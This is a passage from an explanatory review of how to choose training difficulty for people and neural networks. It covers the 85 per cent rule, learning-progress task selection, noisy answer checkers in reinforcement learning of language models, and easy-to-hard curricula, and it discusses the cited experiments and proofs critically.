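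The paper also identifies cases that its derivation does not cover. With more than two classes, the relation between evidence and errors is more complicated, and the best error rate might differ from class to class. The learner in the theory updates after every example, whereas most networks learn from batches. If learning is fast relative to the batch size, the examples may become too easy before the learner has finished the batch, so mixing in harder ones could be better.

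Some learners have no best difficulty in this sense. A Bayesian learner with perfect memory combines all the evidence it has seen, so it reaches the same conclusion from a given set of examples in any order. It can still benefit from a well-chosen set, but the advice to practise on moderately easy examples now and harder ones later applies to learners that move step by step from their current state, as gradient descent does.

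### Tests with people

The experiment that best matches the theory's setting was published nine years before the theory. Liu, Lu and Dosher (2010), in *Augmented Hebbian reweighting*, asked 24 students to judge whether a faint striped pattern, hidden in visual noise, tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a diagonal. Over six days and 1,920 trials, software adjusted the pattern's contrast to hold each student's accuracy near either 65 or 85 per cent. Half of each group heard a beep after every correct answer, and the other half got no feedback.

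The measure of learning was how much the contrast that a student needed fell between the first and last blocks of trials.

| Training accuracy | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 33.2% | 0.7% |
| 85% | 27.5% | 23.2% |

With feedback, the 65 per cent group improved slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the formula for K, training at 65 per cent should take about 1.7 times as many trials as training at 85 per cent. The results provide no evidence of this, but six students in each cell are too few to rule it out.

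The clearer finding is that students without feedback learned when their accuracy was 85 per cent but not when it was 65 per cent. Liu and colleagues explain this with a model in which learners who aren't given the correct answer treat their own answer as correct. That answer is usually right at 85 per cent accuracy, but it is wrong more than a third of the time at 65 per cent. This is a separate reason for keeping accuracy high, and it applies only when learners get no feedback.

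A much larger experiment points towards a success rate of one half. In *Enforcing a high success percentage interferes with reward-based motor learning* (2026), van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues tested 267 visitors to a science museum, aged 7 to 58. The visitors drew circles with a hand they could not see, to give a cartoon bear a nose of the right size. They were not told that the right size was twice that of their first few circles. After each circle, the bear looked happy or sad.

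For one group, the software counted a circle as a success if its error was below the median of that person's last ten. For the other group, the error had to be below the 80th percentile. The intended success rates were 50 and 80 per cent, and the actual rates were 49 and 72 per cent. After 80 circles, the first group was drawing circles 52 per cent larger than at the start and the second group 40 per cent larger, against a target of 100 per cent larger. People in the first group also varied their next attempt more after a failure, which suggests that they explored more.

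Van der Kooij and colleagues reconcile this with the 85 per cent rule by distinguishing two kinds of error, bias and variability. Their visitors at first drew circles that were consistently too small, so they had to shift their average. The learner in the theory has no bias and only needs to become less variable. This fits the mathematics above, where the best success rate is lower for shifting a learner along the curve than for sharpening its perception. The explanation is still post hoc, because the experiment did not include a task that required people to reduce their variability.

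The design also weakens the comparison. Of the 134 people in the group aiming for 50 per cent, 102 had taken part more than a year earlier, for another study, so assignment to the groups was not random. The more generous criterion also made success less informative. On average it allowed larger errors than people had made at the start, so some visitors in that group heard a cheerful sound for circles that were no closer to the target. That group's lower score may reflect poor guidance as much as too few failures. The whole task took about five minutes, and there was no later test of what people retained.

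### Difficulty, memory and the clock

The lack of a later test matters because psychologists have long known that performance during practice is a poor guide to learning. Robert Bjork calls conditions that make practice harder but improve later memory *desirable difficulties*. Spacing is the standard example. Someone who returns to a foreign word after a long gap is more likely to have forgotten it, but if they do recall it, they remember it better afterwards. Bjork concluded that people should practise items when they are about to forget them.

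Hodges and Lohse (2022), in *An extended challenge-based framework for practice design in sports coaching*, argue that a difficulty in practice is more likely to help if it resembles what the athlete will face in competition. For instance, having to react quickly in practice probably helps only if the competition also limits reaction time. Two exercises with the same success rate can therefore differ in value, so a target percentage alone is not enough to choose between them.

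Janet Metcalfe and Nate Kornell give more weight to a student's limited time in their idea of a *region of proximal learning*. They advise students to study items slightly beyond their grasp and leave the hardest for later. Neither idea includes a numerical target for difficulty.

Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, tried to supply one by measuring learning per second. They write the value of practising an item as

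p × (gain from a success ÷ time it takes) + (1 − p) × (gain from a failure ÷ time it takes)

where p is the probability of recalling it. Errors are slow. In their vocabulary task, a wrong answer took about nine seconds, four of them spent reading the correction. If a right answer takes four seconds and both teach equally much, practising words at a recall probability of 94 per cent yields 45 per cent more learning per second than practising them at 40. On those assumptions alone the easiest words would always be best. The spacing effect prevents this, since recalling a word that is still fresh does little to strengthen the memory.

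To find the balance, they fitted a statistical model of memory to data from 132 people learning Japanese words, then simulated students who practised 30 words for 22 minutes and took a test three days later. The software always chose the word whose estimated recall probability was closest to a threshold without exceeding it. The best threshold was 94 per cent. An earlier simulation by other researchers, which did not account for the time that errors take, had found a best threshold of 40 per cent.

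They then ran the experiment with 291 people. Those with thresholds of 86 and 94 per cent remembered 48 and 47 per cent of the words, significantly more than people with thresholds of 40 or 98 per cent, or people who saw each word about every 15 trials regardless of how well they knew it. The advantage over the fixed schedule was about 40 per cent. The group with a threshold of 70 per cent fell in between and did not differ significantly from any other group. The results are therefore stronger evidence against thresholds of 40 and 98 per cent than for any particular threshold as the best.

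The good result at 86 per cent does not confirm the 85 per cent rule, because the reasons behind the two numbers have little in common. The rule concerns choices between two options, whereas Eglington and Pavlik studied word recall, and their argument depends on forgetting and the time spent on corrections. Their thresholds are also upper limits, so early in practice, when most words are new, the actual chance of recall is well below the threshold. They expect lower thresholds to work better wherever learners gain more from failures than from successes, or wherever failures take less time.

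The perceptual theory can also account for the extra time that errors take. If an error takes two and a half times as long as a correct answer, the accuracy that maximises progress per second rises only from 84 to about 87 per cent.

### Attention and motivation

Intermediate difficulty appeals partly because it feels right, and some of the evidence that writers cite for it concerns interest rather than learning. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 7- and 8-month-old infants animated scenes in which toys appeared from behind boxes with varying predictability. A statistical model estimated how surprising each event was, given what the infant had already seen. In both experiments, one with 42 infants and the other with 30, infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising.

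In the first experiment, infants were most interested in events to which the model gave a probability of roughly 40 per cent, though the effect was small and only just statistically significant. The effect was considerably larger in the second experiment. But the infants had no task to succeed or fail at, and the researchers measured only where the infants looked. Kidd and colleagues leave open whether the preference makes infants learn faster.

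Adults may enjoy a higher success rate than the one that teaches them most. Van der Kooij and colleagues cite advice from teaching and sports coaching to aim for 80 per cent success. They also cite an earlier study of an online game, in which players reported the most motivation at about that level but kept playing longest at about 63 per cent, so two measures of motivation can give different results. In the circle-drawing experiment, motivation did not differ between the groups. Both averaged 3.8 on a five-point scale, and about 60 per cent of each group chose to go on drawing while they waited. The group with more failures reported feeling more nervous.

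Encouragement can fail to help even when the task stays the same. In *Motivation and Intelligence Drive Auditory Perceptual Learning* (2010), people practised telling apart tones that were in fact identical. One group's answers were marked right on 90 per cent of trials and another's on 10 per cent, while a third group received no feedback. Only the 10 per cent group became significantly better at distinguishing tones that really differed. The differences between the groups were only just significant, but they count against the idea that learners need frequent success to improve.

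For a person practising voluntarily over months, a success rate that keeps them coming back could still matter more than the rate at which they learn most per trial. Five-minute experiments cannot show whether it does. Motivation is not a concern for a network trained by gradient descent, which completes as many trials as its developers pay for.

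## The case for following learning progress

Suppose the software that marks one mathematics problem is faulty and passes or fails answers at random, with equal probability. A model's success rate on that problem will stay at 50 per cent however much it practises, so a rule that selects by p(1 − p) will favour the problem in every round. GRPO makes the answers that happened to pass in one group more likely and those that failed less likely, but the next group is as likely to undo the change as to extend it. Rutherford and colleagues excluded such tasks from the scope of their method, but a trainer with thousands of problems and imperfect checkers may not be able to exclude them.

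*Learning progress* is the rate at which performance on a task is changing. In its simplest form it is

learning progress = p(now) − p(k updates ago)

Four invented tasks show how differently the two signals can rank the same options.

| Task | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | p(1 − p) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 98% | 98% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Improving | 15% | 30% | 0.21 | +0.15 |
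| Random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The random task comes first by p(1 − p), and the improving task comes first by learning progress.

A task's progress, summed over the whole of training, equals its final success rate minus its initial one. A teacher that maximizes total progress across all tasks therefore also maximizes the sum of their final success rates. Predicting a coin toss adds nothing to that total, even if the success rate appears to rise and fall during training.

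### From curious robots to bandit algorithms

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of rewarding a learner for progress to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One version of it, *compression progress*, is the number of bits a learner saves when encoding the same observations after its model improves. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits however much the learner studies it. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the learner needs 1,000 bits while it assumes the coin is fair and about 469 once it has discovered the bias, a gain of about 531.

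In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner applied a related measure to robots. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) describes progress in that work as a fall in prediction error. A robot that sought large errors would stay with whatever it could never predict, such as the static on an untuned television, whereas one that sought falling errors would move on because its errors on the static would not fall.

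Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, turned this into a general method for training networks. They treat the choice of task as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Their algorithm, Exp3.S, keeps a weight w for each of N tasks and picks task i with probability

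(1 − ε) · e^wᵢ / (sum of e^w over all tasks) + ε/N

The second term guarantees every task an occasional trial. After training on a batch from the chosen task, the algorithm divides the measured progress by the processing time and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. It then divides this value by the probability of having picked the task, so that rarely chosen tasks are not at a disadvantage, and adds the result to that task's weight. It also shares a little weight among all the tasks at each step, which lets a neglected task return when the learner is ready for it.

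Graves and colleagues compared several measures of progress. Of those that worked well, *prediction gain* requires the least computation. It is the drop in the model's error on an example after training on that same example. This measure can show progress even on a fair coin toss, where there is nothing to learn. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.5, sees heads, and moves to 0.55, its error on that toss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, an apparent gain of 0.095, but its expected error on a fresh toss rises by 0.005. Measuring the gain on a second example from the same task removes this bias but adds noise and requires an extra evaluation. *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* (2019) reports that the biased measure still generally did best in Graves and colleagues' experiments. On three sets of tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress in some cases halved the time that networks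 took to reach a satisfactory level of performance.

Matiisen and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time, with simpler bandits. One of their teachers keeps a running average Q of each task's recent changes in score:

new Q = α × (latest change) + (1 − α) × old Q

and mostly picks the task with the largest Q. Another fits a straight line through each task's last few scores and uses its slope. Both versions can take the absolute value, so that a task whose score is falling also gets attention, because a falling score suggests that the learner is forgetting.

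Automatic teachers trained a network to add numbers of up to nine digits. Teachers that used the absolute value of learning progress beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-designed schedule. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the manual schedule was hard to beat. In a maze built in the video game Minecraft, an agent that trained only on the full maze made no progress, and one that trained on a uniform mix of five stages progressed slowly. The automatic teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned schedule. These results, which are averages of three runs, suggest that the main benefit of an automatic teacher is that nobody has to know the right order of tasks in advance.

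Chartouny and colleagues also argue for absolute values, partly because people explore more after a familiar task suddenly changes. They add that the field has no standard formula for learning progress. With absolute values, however, chance fluctuations no longer cancel out. If a trainer compares two sets of eight attempts at a coin toss, the average difference in success rate is zero, but the average absolute difference is about 0.20, which is more than the true progress of the improving task in the table. Averaging the changes before taking the absolute value, as Matiisen and colleagues do, reduces this problem without removing it.

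### What people choose

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked 382 people online to guess which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. The monsters came in four families. In the easiest family, one visible feature decided the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the software chose the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants had 250 trials in which they could choose the family. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and gave the others no goal.

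The people expecting a test spent 37 per cent of their free trials on the random family, more than on any other. Those without a goal spent 23 per cent there and preferred the easiest family. The instruction to learn therefore led people to practise more on the one family that could not be learned, although their final overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 79 per cent against 76 for those without a goal.

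Ten and colleagues then fitted models to the choices. In one model, a family's appeal depended on recent accuracy. In another it depended on learning progress (the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the last 15 trials), and in a third on both. The combined model fitted best for 71 per cent of the people with a test and 74 per cent of those without one. Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought low accuracy. The researchers grouped people afterwards by their choices, so the gap does not establish that following progress caused better learning.

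Poli, Meyer and colleagues also found, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more learning progress there. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), 102 children playing a touchscreen game preferred activities that were newer to them and offered more progress.

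### Faulty answer checkers

A checker for a language model seldom tosses a coin outright, but it can come partway there. Tests for a computer program may miss a bug, or reject a correct program that formats its output in an unexpected way. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a checker by the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. They call the difference between these shares J. A perfect checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. The success rate that the trainer observes is then

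observed rate = share of wrong answers accepted + J × true success rate

If a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, a problem the model never solves appears to have a success rate of 20 per cent, and one it always solves a success rate of 90 per cent. With eight rollouts per problem, the unsolved problem produces a mix of passes and fails 83 per cent of the time, and the mastered problem does so 57 per cent of the time. A filter that drops only groups with uniform results would therefore keep each problem most of the time.

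J also determines the direction of learning, because correct answers receive J more reward than wrong ones on average. When J is positive, training makes correct answers more likely. When it is zero, their probability doesn't change on average, and when it is negative, the model gets worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts. Before training, the model's accuracy on a separate set of problems was 12.8 per cent. Each figure below is the average of five runs after two passes through the data.

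| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Their theory predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, only more slowly. The runs were too short to confirm this.

Following learning progress protects training from random verdicts (J = 0), because the observed success rate stays flat. It does not protect against consistently wrong verdicts (negative J). The observed rate then rises as the true rate falls, because the formula multiplies the true rate by J. For example, if an answer key contains a wrong answer, the model can go from matching it 10 per cent of the time to matching it 90 per cent of the time, and a teacher that relies on the same key will record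 this as excellent progress.

### Equal success rates, different futures

When the checker is reliable, choosing tasks by success rate often gives the same tasks as choosing them by learning progress. In the simplest model of GRPO that Rad and colleagues analyse, the expected gain on a problem is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the success rate, so progress can be predicted from the success rate alone. Measuring progress separately is worthwhile only if problems with equal success rates respond differently to training.

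Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes and tracked its success rate on each one. They found that problems with similar success rates at the start diverged sharply during training. This pattern was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the training on two smaller samples that shared 256 problems, the shared problems that proved learnable in one sample closely matched those in the other.

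They labelled 41 per cent of the problems learnable. Training on these alone took 3.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of training on the full set, which was also about 41 per cent. But the labels came from the full 20-pass run, so this result shows the benefit of knowing the outcome in advance. Of the 1,201 problems left out, the model had already mastered 659 and made little progress on 527. A filter on success rates would also have removed the mastered ones. Only the problems that start near zero need more than a single measurement, which cannot separate those that will improve from those that won't.

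A second experiment better isolates the effect of progress. Zhou and colleagues grouped problems by starting success rate, then split each group in half by how much the problems' success rates had risen in a trial run. They trained a model on each half.

| Average starting success rate | Best accuracy, larger rise | Best accuracy, smaller rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 43.4% | 33.8% |
| 17% | 39.1% | 36.1% |
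| 68% | 39.8% | 38.7% |

The problems that had risen more were better training material in every group, and the same was true for logic puzzles. The large gap in the top row is between the two models' peak scores. Their averages over the whole of training were closer, at 35.5 and 33.8 per cent.

For practical use, Zhou and colleagues propose TrajVal, which estimates progress from a trial run on a small sample. They train on 512 problems for 20 passes, then test the model from before and after this trial on every problem in the full collection. Each problem's score is

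(1 − success rate before) × (rise in success rate, or zero if it fell)

and the main run draws high-scoring problems more often. On mathematics, this reached the best accuracy of uniform sampling in 66 per cent of the steps with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and in 60 per cent with a model of four billion. It also slightly outperformed BOTS, a scheduler that aims for a success rate of one half, with a best accuracy of 41.1 per cent against 40.4 on the smaller model and 51.9 against 50.8 on the larger.

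These comparisons leave out the trial run. Zhou and colleagues describe it as using about 3 per cent of the problems, but that counts only distinct problems, and the model goes through them 20 times. That makes 10,240 visits, or 59 per cent of the 17,398 in the main mathematics run. The main run saves at most 40 per cent of its steps, so a trial used only once takes more computation than it saves. The balance improves if the scores are reused. Scores from the 1.7-billion-parameter model let the larger one reach the uniform-sampling result in 66 per cent of the steps, and a trial on a small model also takes less computation per visit.

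The evidence that the measured rise causes the improvement is also weaker than the matched comparison suggests. On mathematics with the smaller model, scoring problems by the starting success rate alone gave a best accuracy of 40.8 per cent, and scoring them by the rise alone gave 40.9 per cent. Each took 86 per cent of the baseline's steps, while combining the two took 66 per cent. Doubling the trial sample to 1,024 problems made the results worse, which is hard to explain except by noise, and each figure averages only two runs.

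### Estimating improvement after every update

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, avoid the separate trial by training a second model, the curator, alongside the first. At each step, the curator chooses 256 problems from 2,048 random candidates. The main model attempts each one eight times and updates, and then the method estimates the improvement on each problem as the average over its rollouts of

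(new probability of the rollout ÷ old probability) × advantage

The estimate is high if the update has made the successful rollouts more likely and the failed ones less likely. To compute it, the updated model only has to score the existing rollouts, not generate new ones. A bandit algorithm then adjusts the curator to favour problems similar to those with high estimates.

The comparison covered uniform sampling; SEC, which favours categories of problems with large positive or negative advantages; and prompt curriculum learning (PCL), which picks problems with a predicted success rate near 50 per cent. The figures are the highest accuracies a three-billion-parameter model reached within 100 steps.

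| Test | Uniform | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 37.6% |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7% | 27.9% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

Actor-Curator beat PCL on all five tests, but uniform sampling beat all three selection methods on MATH500. AIME has only 30 problems, so Actor-Curator's seemingly large lead over uniform sampling there is nine correct answers to seven. The curator added 9 to 19 per cent to training time, depending on the model and the problems.

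The improvement estimate has the same weakness as prediction gain, because it uses the rollouts that the model has just trained on. For example, four of eight rollouts might pass on a problem whose verdicts are random. If the update then makes each passing rollout 2 per cent more likely and each failing one 2 per cent less likely, the formula gives an improvement of one percentage point, although the model has learned nothing. Gu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but in the proof they treat the updated model as independent of those rollouts. Actor-Curator may therefore still favour problems with random verdicts. Its results do not test this, because they come from puzzles and mathematics with reliable checkers.

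### The price of measuring a change

Those who favour choosing tasks by success rate can reply that a change in the rate is much harder to measure than the rate itself. About 84 attempts are enough to estimate a success rate of 30 per cent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. A trainer needs about 700 attempts before a rise from 30 to 35 per cent, and 700 after it, to distinguish the rise from chance with the same confidence. Zhou and colleagues use 16 rollouts per problem, which gives the difference between two measured success rates near 50 per cent a standard error of 18 percentage points.

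Learning progress can also be measured only after it has happened. A teacher must test the learner on a task at two different times to measure any progress, but the main mathematics run in Zhou and colleagues' experiments goes through its problems only once. Until the learner starts to improve on a difficult task, measured progress is zero, just as it is on an impossible one. Past progress helps the teacher choose the next task only if progress continues smoothly. Matiisen and colleagues assume that it does, but a sudden breakthrough or plateau would violate that assumption.

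Grouping similar tasks lets a trainer measure learning progress with fewer attempts at each problem, by combining results across the group. In the experiments of 2017, each task was a family of problems, such as adding five-digit numbers, with a practically unlimited supply of examples. A collection of 17,000 separate competition problems has no such obvious families, and a model that improves on some problems in a trainer's chosen group may not improve on the others.

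## The case for moving from easy to hard

The argument for an easy-to-hard curriculum is that an easy task can be worth practising because it makes harder tasks learnable. A trainer can't tell from a task's success rate or learning progress whether practice on another task would make it learnable, and so has to judge the whole sequence of tasks, not only what the learner gains from each one now.

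### Starting small

In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Many of the sentences had nested clauses, so that a verb had to agree with a noun several words back. The network failed when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when trained on simple sentences first. It also succeeded with the full range from the start if Elman limited its memory to a few words at first and then extended it. Later simulations by Douglas Rohde and David Plaut did not reproduce the advantage.

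Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues gave the idea its current name, "curriculum learning", in 2009. They define a curriculum as a series of training distributions that starts with easy examples and adds harder ones until the last one matches the full dataset. They explain why this might work by drawing on *continuation methods*, which tackle a hard optimisation problem by first solving a smoothed version of it.

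Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is w² + 10(1 − cos 2πw). The error is lowest at w = 0, but the curve also dips near 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gradient descent with small steps that starts near 3 will stay there. Averaging the error around each point, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, shrinks the ripples to less than 1 per cent of their height and leaves only the dip at 0. A learner that descends this smoothed curve, then follows the minimum as the smoothing is gradually removed, ends at w = 0.

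Bengio and colleagues proposed that training on easy examples works like descending a smoothed version of the network's error curve. This was a hypothesis, because examples that a person finds easy are not guaranteed to smooth that curve.

### Easy for the best model, hard for the current one

Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) proved in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* that a model learns faster from easy examples in linear regression, where it predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They define an example's difficulty as the error the best possible model would still make on it, so an example with a badly wrong label stays difficult however good the learner becomes.

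Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its prediction is w itself. The best value of w is 3, the current value is 1 and the step size is 0.1. An easy example has the label 3. A difficult example has a label that is off by 5, equally likely to be 8 or −2.

| Example | Current squared error | w after one update | Squared distance from 3 (before: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, label 3 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
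| Difficult, label 8 | 49 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| Difficult, label −2 | 9 | 0.4 | 6.76 |

The difficult examples leave an average squared distance of 3.56, so the easy example brings the model closer to the best value on average. This illustrates the main theorem, that expected progress falls as ideal difficulty rises. (The paper's abstract states the reverse.) But of the two difficult examples, the one with the larger current error helps more. Weinshall and colleagues also prove that, among examples of equal ideal difficulty, progress is faster on those the current model gets more wrong, provided the steps are small and the data meet a condition on their distribution.

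The advice to begin with easy examples is therefore compatible with the advice to practise what you get wrong, as long as "easy" means easy for the best model and "wrong" means wrong for the current one. Practising what you get wrong can fail when examples differ in ideal difficulty. Once w has reached 3, for example, only the mislabelled examples have any error, and each of them pushes w away from its best value.

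A trainer doesn't have the best model, so Weinshall and colleagues estimated difficulty with a different network that had already learned to recognise images. They trained new networks to tell apart five kinds of small mammal. Easy-first training sped up the early stages in every case. It also raised the final accuracy of a network with 4,557 parameters, but made no difference to the final accuracy of one with 1.2 million. Across their experiments, final accuracy improved only when the task was hard for the network.

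### Why order may leave no trace

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, asked why ordering examples from easy to hard reliably helps animals and people but helps artificial networks so little. In their model, a one-layer network sorts examples into two classes, and half of its inputs are irrelevant to the answer. The irrelevant inputs are all zero in easy examples and vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

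When the network saw each example only once, easy-first training was faster than shuffled training, with little difference in final accuracy. But if the network began with large weights, training on the hard examples first gave the best results.

Most networks see their training data many times, and under that kind of training the advantage of order disappeared. The error in this model is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If training continues until it reaches the bottom, the result depends only on the last set of examples. For instance, a final stage with error (w − 3)² always ends at w = 3, whatever happened in the earlier stages.

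Saglietti and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from where the easy stage ended, to preserve that stage's effect. If the easy stage ended at w = 2 and the penalty is (w − 2)², the final stage ends at 2.5. With this kind of penalty, easy-first training became more accurate than training on all the data at once if few of the inputs were relevant. When more than half were relevant, splitting the data into stages could do harm.

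This fits a human experiment they cite, in which participants learned to classify cartoon demons. Starting with exaggerated examples helped a lot when three-quarters of the features were irrelevant, but did not help when all of them mattered. In both the model and the experiment, easy examples mainly helped the learner learn which features to ignore.

Deep networks do not have bowl-shaped error functions, so the order of training could in principle have a lasting effect on them. Saglietti and colleagues note that experiments show no clear sign of such an effect, and ordering the examples brought hardly any benefit in large tests on standard image collections.

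### A gap in the number of updates

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* that, for one kind of task, a network needs fewer updates when its training examples are ordered from easy to hard than when it draws on the same data without that ordering. Each example has d inputs, each either +1 or −1, and its label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k inputs determine the label.

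This is difficult for gradient descent because flipping any one of the relevant inputs flips the label. Suppose five inputs out of 100 are relevant. If +1 and −1 are equally common, no single input correlates with the label, and even someone who knows four of the five relevant inputs can only guess. Now suppose only 1 per cent of inputs are −1. A label of −1 then nearly always means that exactly one of the five relevant inputs is −1. Each relevant input has a correlation of 0.43 with the label and the others have zero, so the learner can pick out the five one by one.

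Abbe and colleagues call examples with few −1s *sparse* and the others *dense*, and consider a dataset in which sparse examples are very rare. A network trained on the sparse examples first, and then on everything, learns the function in about d updates. If the sparse share is around d^−(3 + δ), for some positive δ, and k is at least 6, a network trained on the shuffled data needs at least about d^(1 + δ) updates. With d = 100 inputs and δ = 1, that is roughly 100 updates with the curriculum and at least 10,000 without it, ignoring constants and logarithms. Only one example in 100 million is then sparse, so the sparse examples hardly affect the gradient in shuffled training.

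The two halves of the result cover different networks. The guarantee for the curriculum applies to a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with a specially chosen error function. The lower bound covers any fully connected network with up to about d parameters, but only if the training method adds random noise to the gradients. No one has proved such a bound for ordinary gradient descent. Abbe and colleagues also do not prove that the curriculum needs fewer examples, although it often did in their experiments.

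Those experiments used a larger network that trained all its layers together. The curriculum saved many updates when sparse examples were rare, saved few or none as they became common, and did harm when they made up half the data. It also helped less with more complicated functions. For a function that added a product of five inputs to half the product of six other inputs, starting with sparse examples helped the network learn the first product but not the second.

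### Splitting a rare success into likely ones

In all these results, the learner is given the right answer for every example. A model that instead learns from its own attempts gets no signal from a problem it never solves, so training on easier problems first can determine whether it learns anything from the harder ones.

Suppose a problem requires six correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. A model that picks at random succeeds once in a million attempts, so only one in 125,000 groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. If the model instead practises the first choice until it is reliable, then the first two, and so on, it starts each stage with a success rate of 10 per cent, because only one choice is new. At that rate, 57 per cent of groups contain a success. Even if each stage took 1,000 attempts to master, all six would take only 6,000.

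In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general condition. They measure the difficulty of a stage by how rare its correct solutions are for the model that enters it. A curriculum then improves efficiency if and only if its stages together are no harder, up to constant factors, than the target is for the original model. This is true almost by definition. More usefully, they identify a case where the stages need far fewer samples. If the target takes C^L samples to learn directly, and each of L stages takes only C, the curriculum takes L × C in total.

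They prove that this happens in a simplified model of reasoning, in which the model takes k steps and at first chooses evenly among about d options at each one. Direct training needs at least about d^(2k + 2) samples, while a curriculum needs at most about (k + 1)d². With ten options and six steps, that is at least about 10^14 samples for direct training and at most about 700 for a curriculum. The exponents are higher than in the example above because a wrong path can reach the right answer by luck, and distinguishing a small real advantage from luck takes many samples.

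The theorem covers two kinds of curriculum. In the first, the model must produce longer and longer parts of the solution. In the second, it is given the beginning of a correct solution, with less of it provided at each stage. The first requires a way to check intermediate results, and the second requires correct partial solutions. Direct training needs neither, so some of the curriculum's advantage comes from extra information. In addition, the bound for direct training is for a single, very large update, while the curriculum gets one update per stage.

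In a simulation that matched the theory, with three relevant inputs out of eight, the curricula needed 76 samples, while direct training needed 1,600,076. Bu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), competition mathematics (MATH) and block-stacking puzzles (Blocksworld). The figures are the share of problems solved in one attempt.

| Training | Countdown | MATH | Blocksworld |
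|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, no curriculum | 5.2% | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| Growing length | 9.4% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Shrinking hints | 9.4% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Both curricula helped on Countdown, where a puzzle that needs three operations contains smaller puzzles of the same kind. On the other two collections, one curriculum did better than plain GRPO and the other did worse. The differences were much smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because real problems rarely divide into stages of equal difficulty.

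### A mixture without a schedule

Bu and colleagues' curricula move through their stages in a fixed order. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that mixing easy examples in with the hard ones can be enough. Their model is given two chains of n linked points, shuffled together, and must output the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It can write down points along the way, but is rewarded only for the final answer. An example is easy if the starting point is close to the end.

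If a fixed share of the examples starts within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow links reliably in a time that grows roughly as n². It can then follow chains of any length, including from starting points it never saw in training. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. The proof concerns a single attention layer that is already slightly biased towards moving forward along a link.

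Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on a three-billion-parameter language model, using problems in which each variable depends on others through a system of equations. All figures are for test problems at difficulty level 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

A model that never trained above level 10 did much better at level 15 than one that trained only on level 15. Training only on very easy problems also failed. In a further experiment, including easy levels still helped when the researchers kept the number of levels and the share of the hardest problems constant, so the benefit did not come from variety alone.

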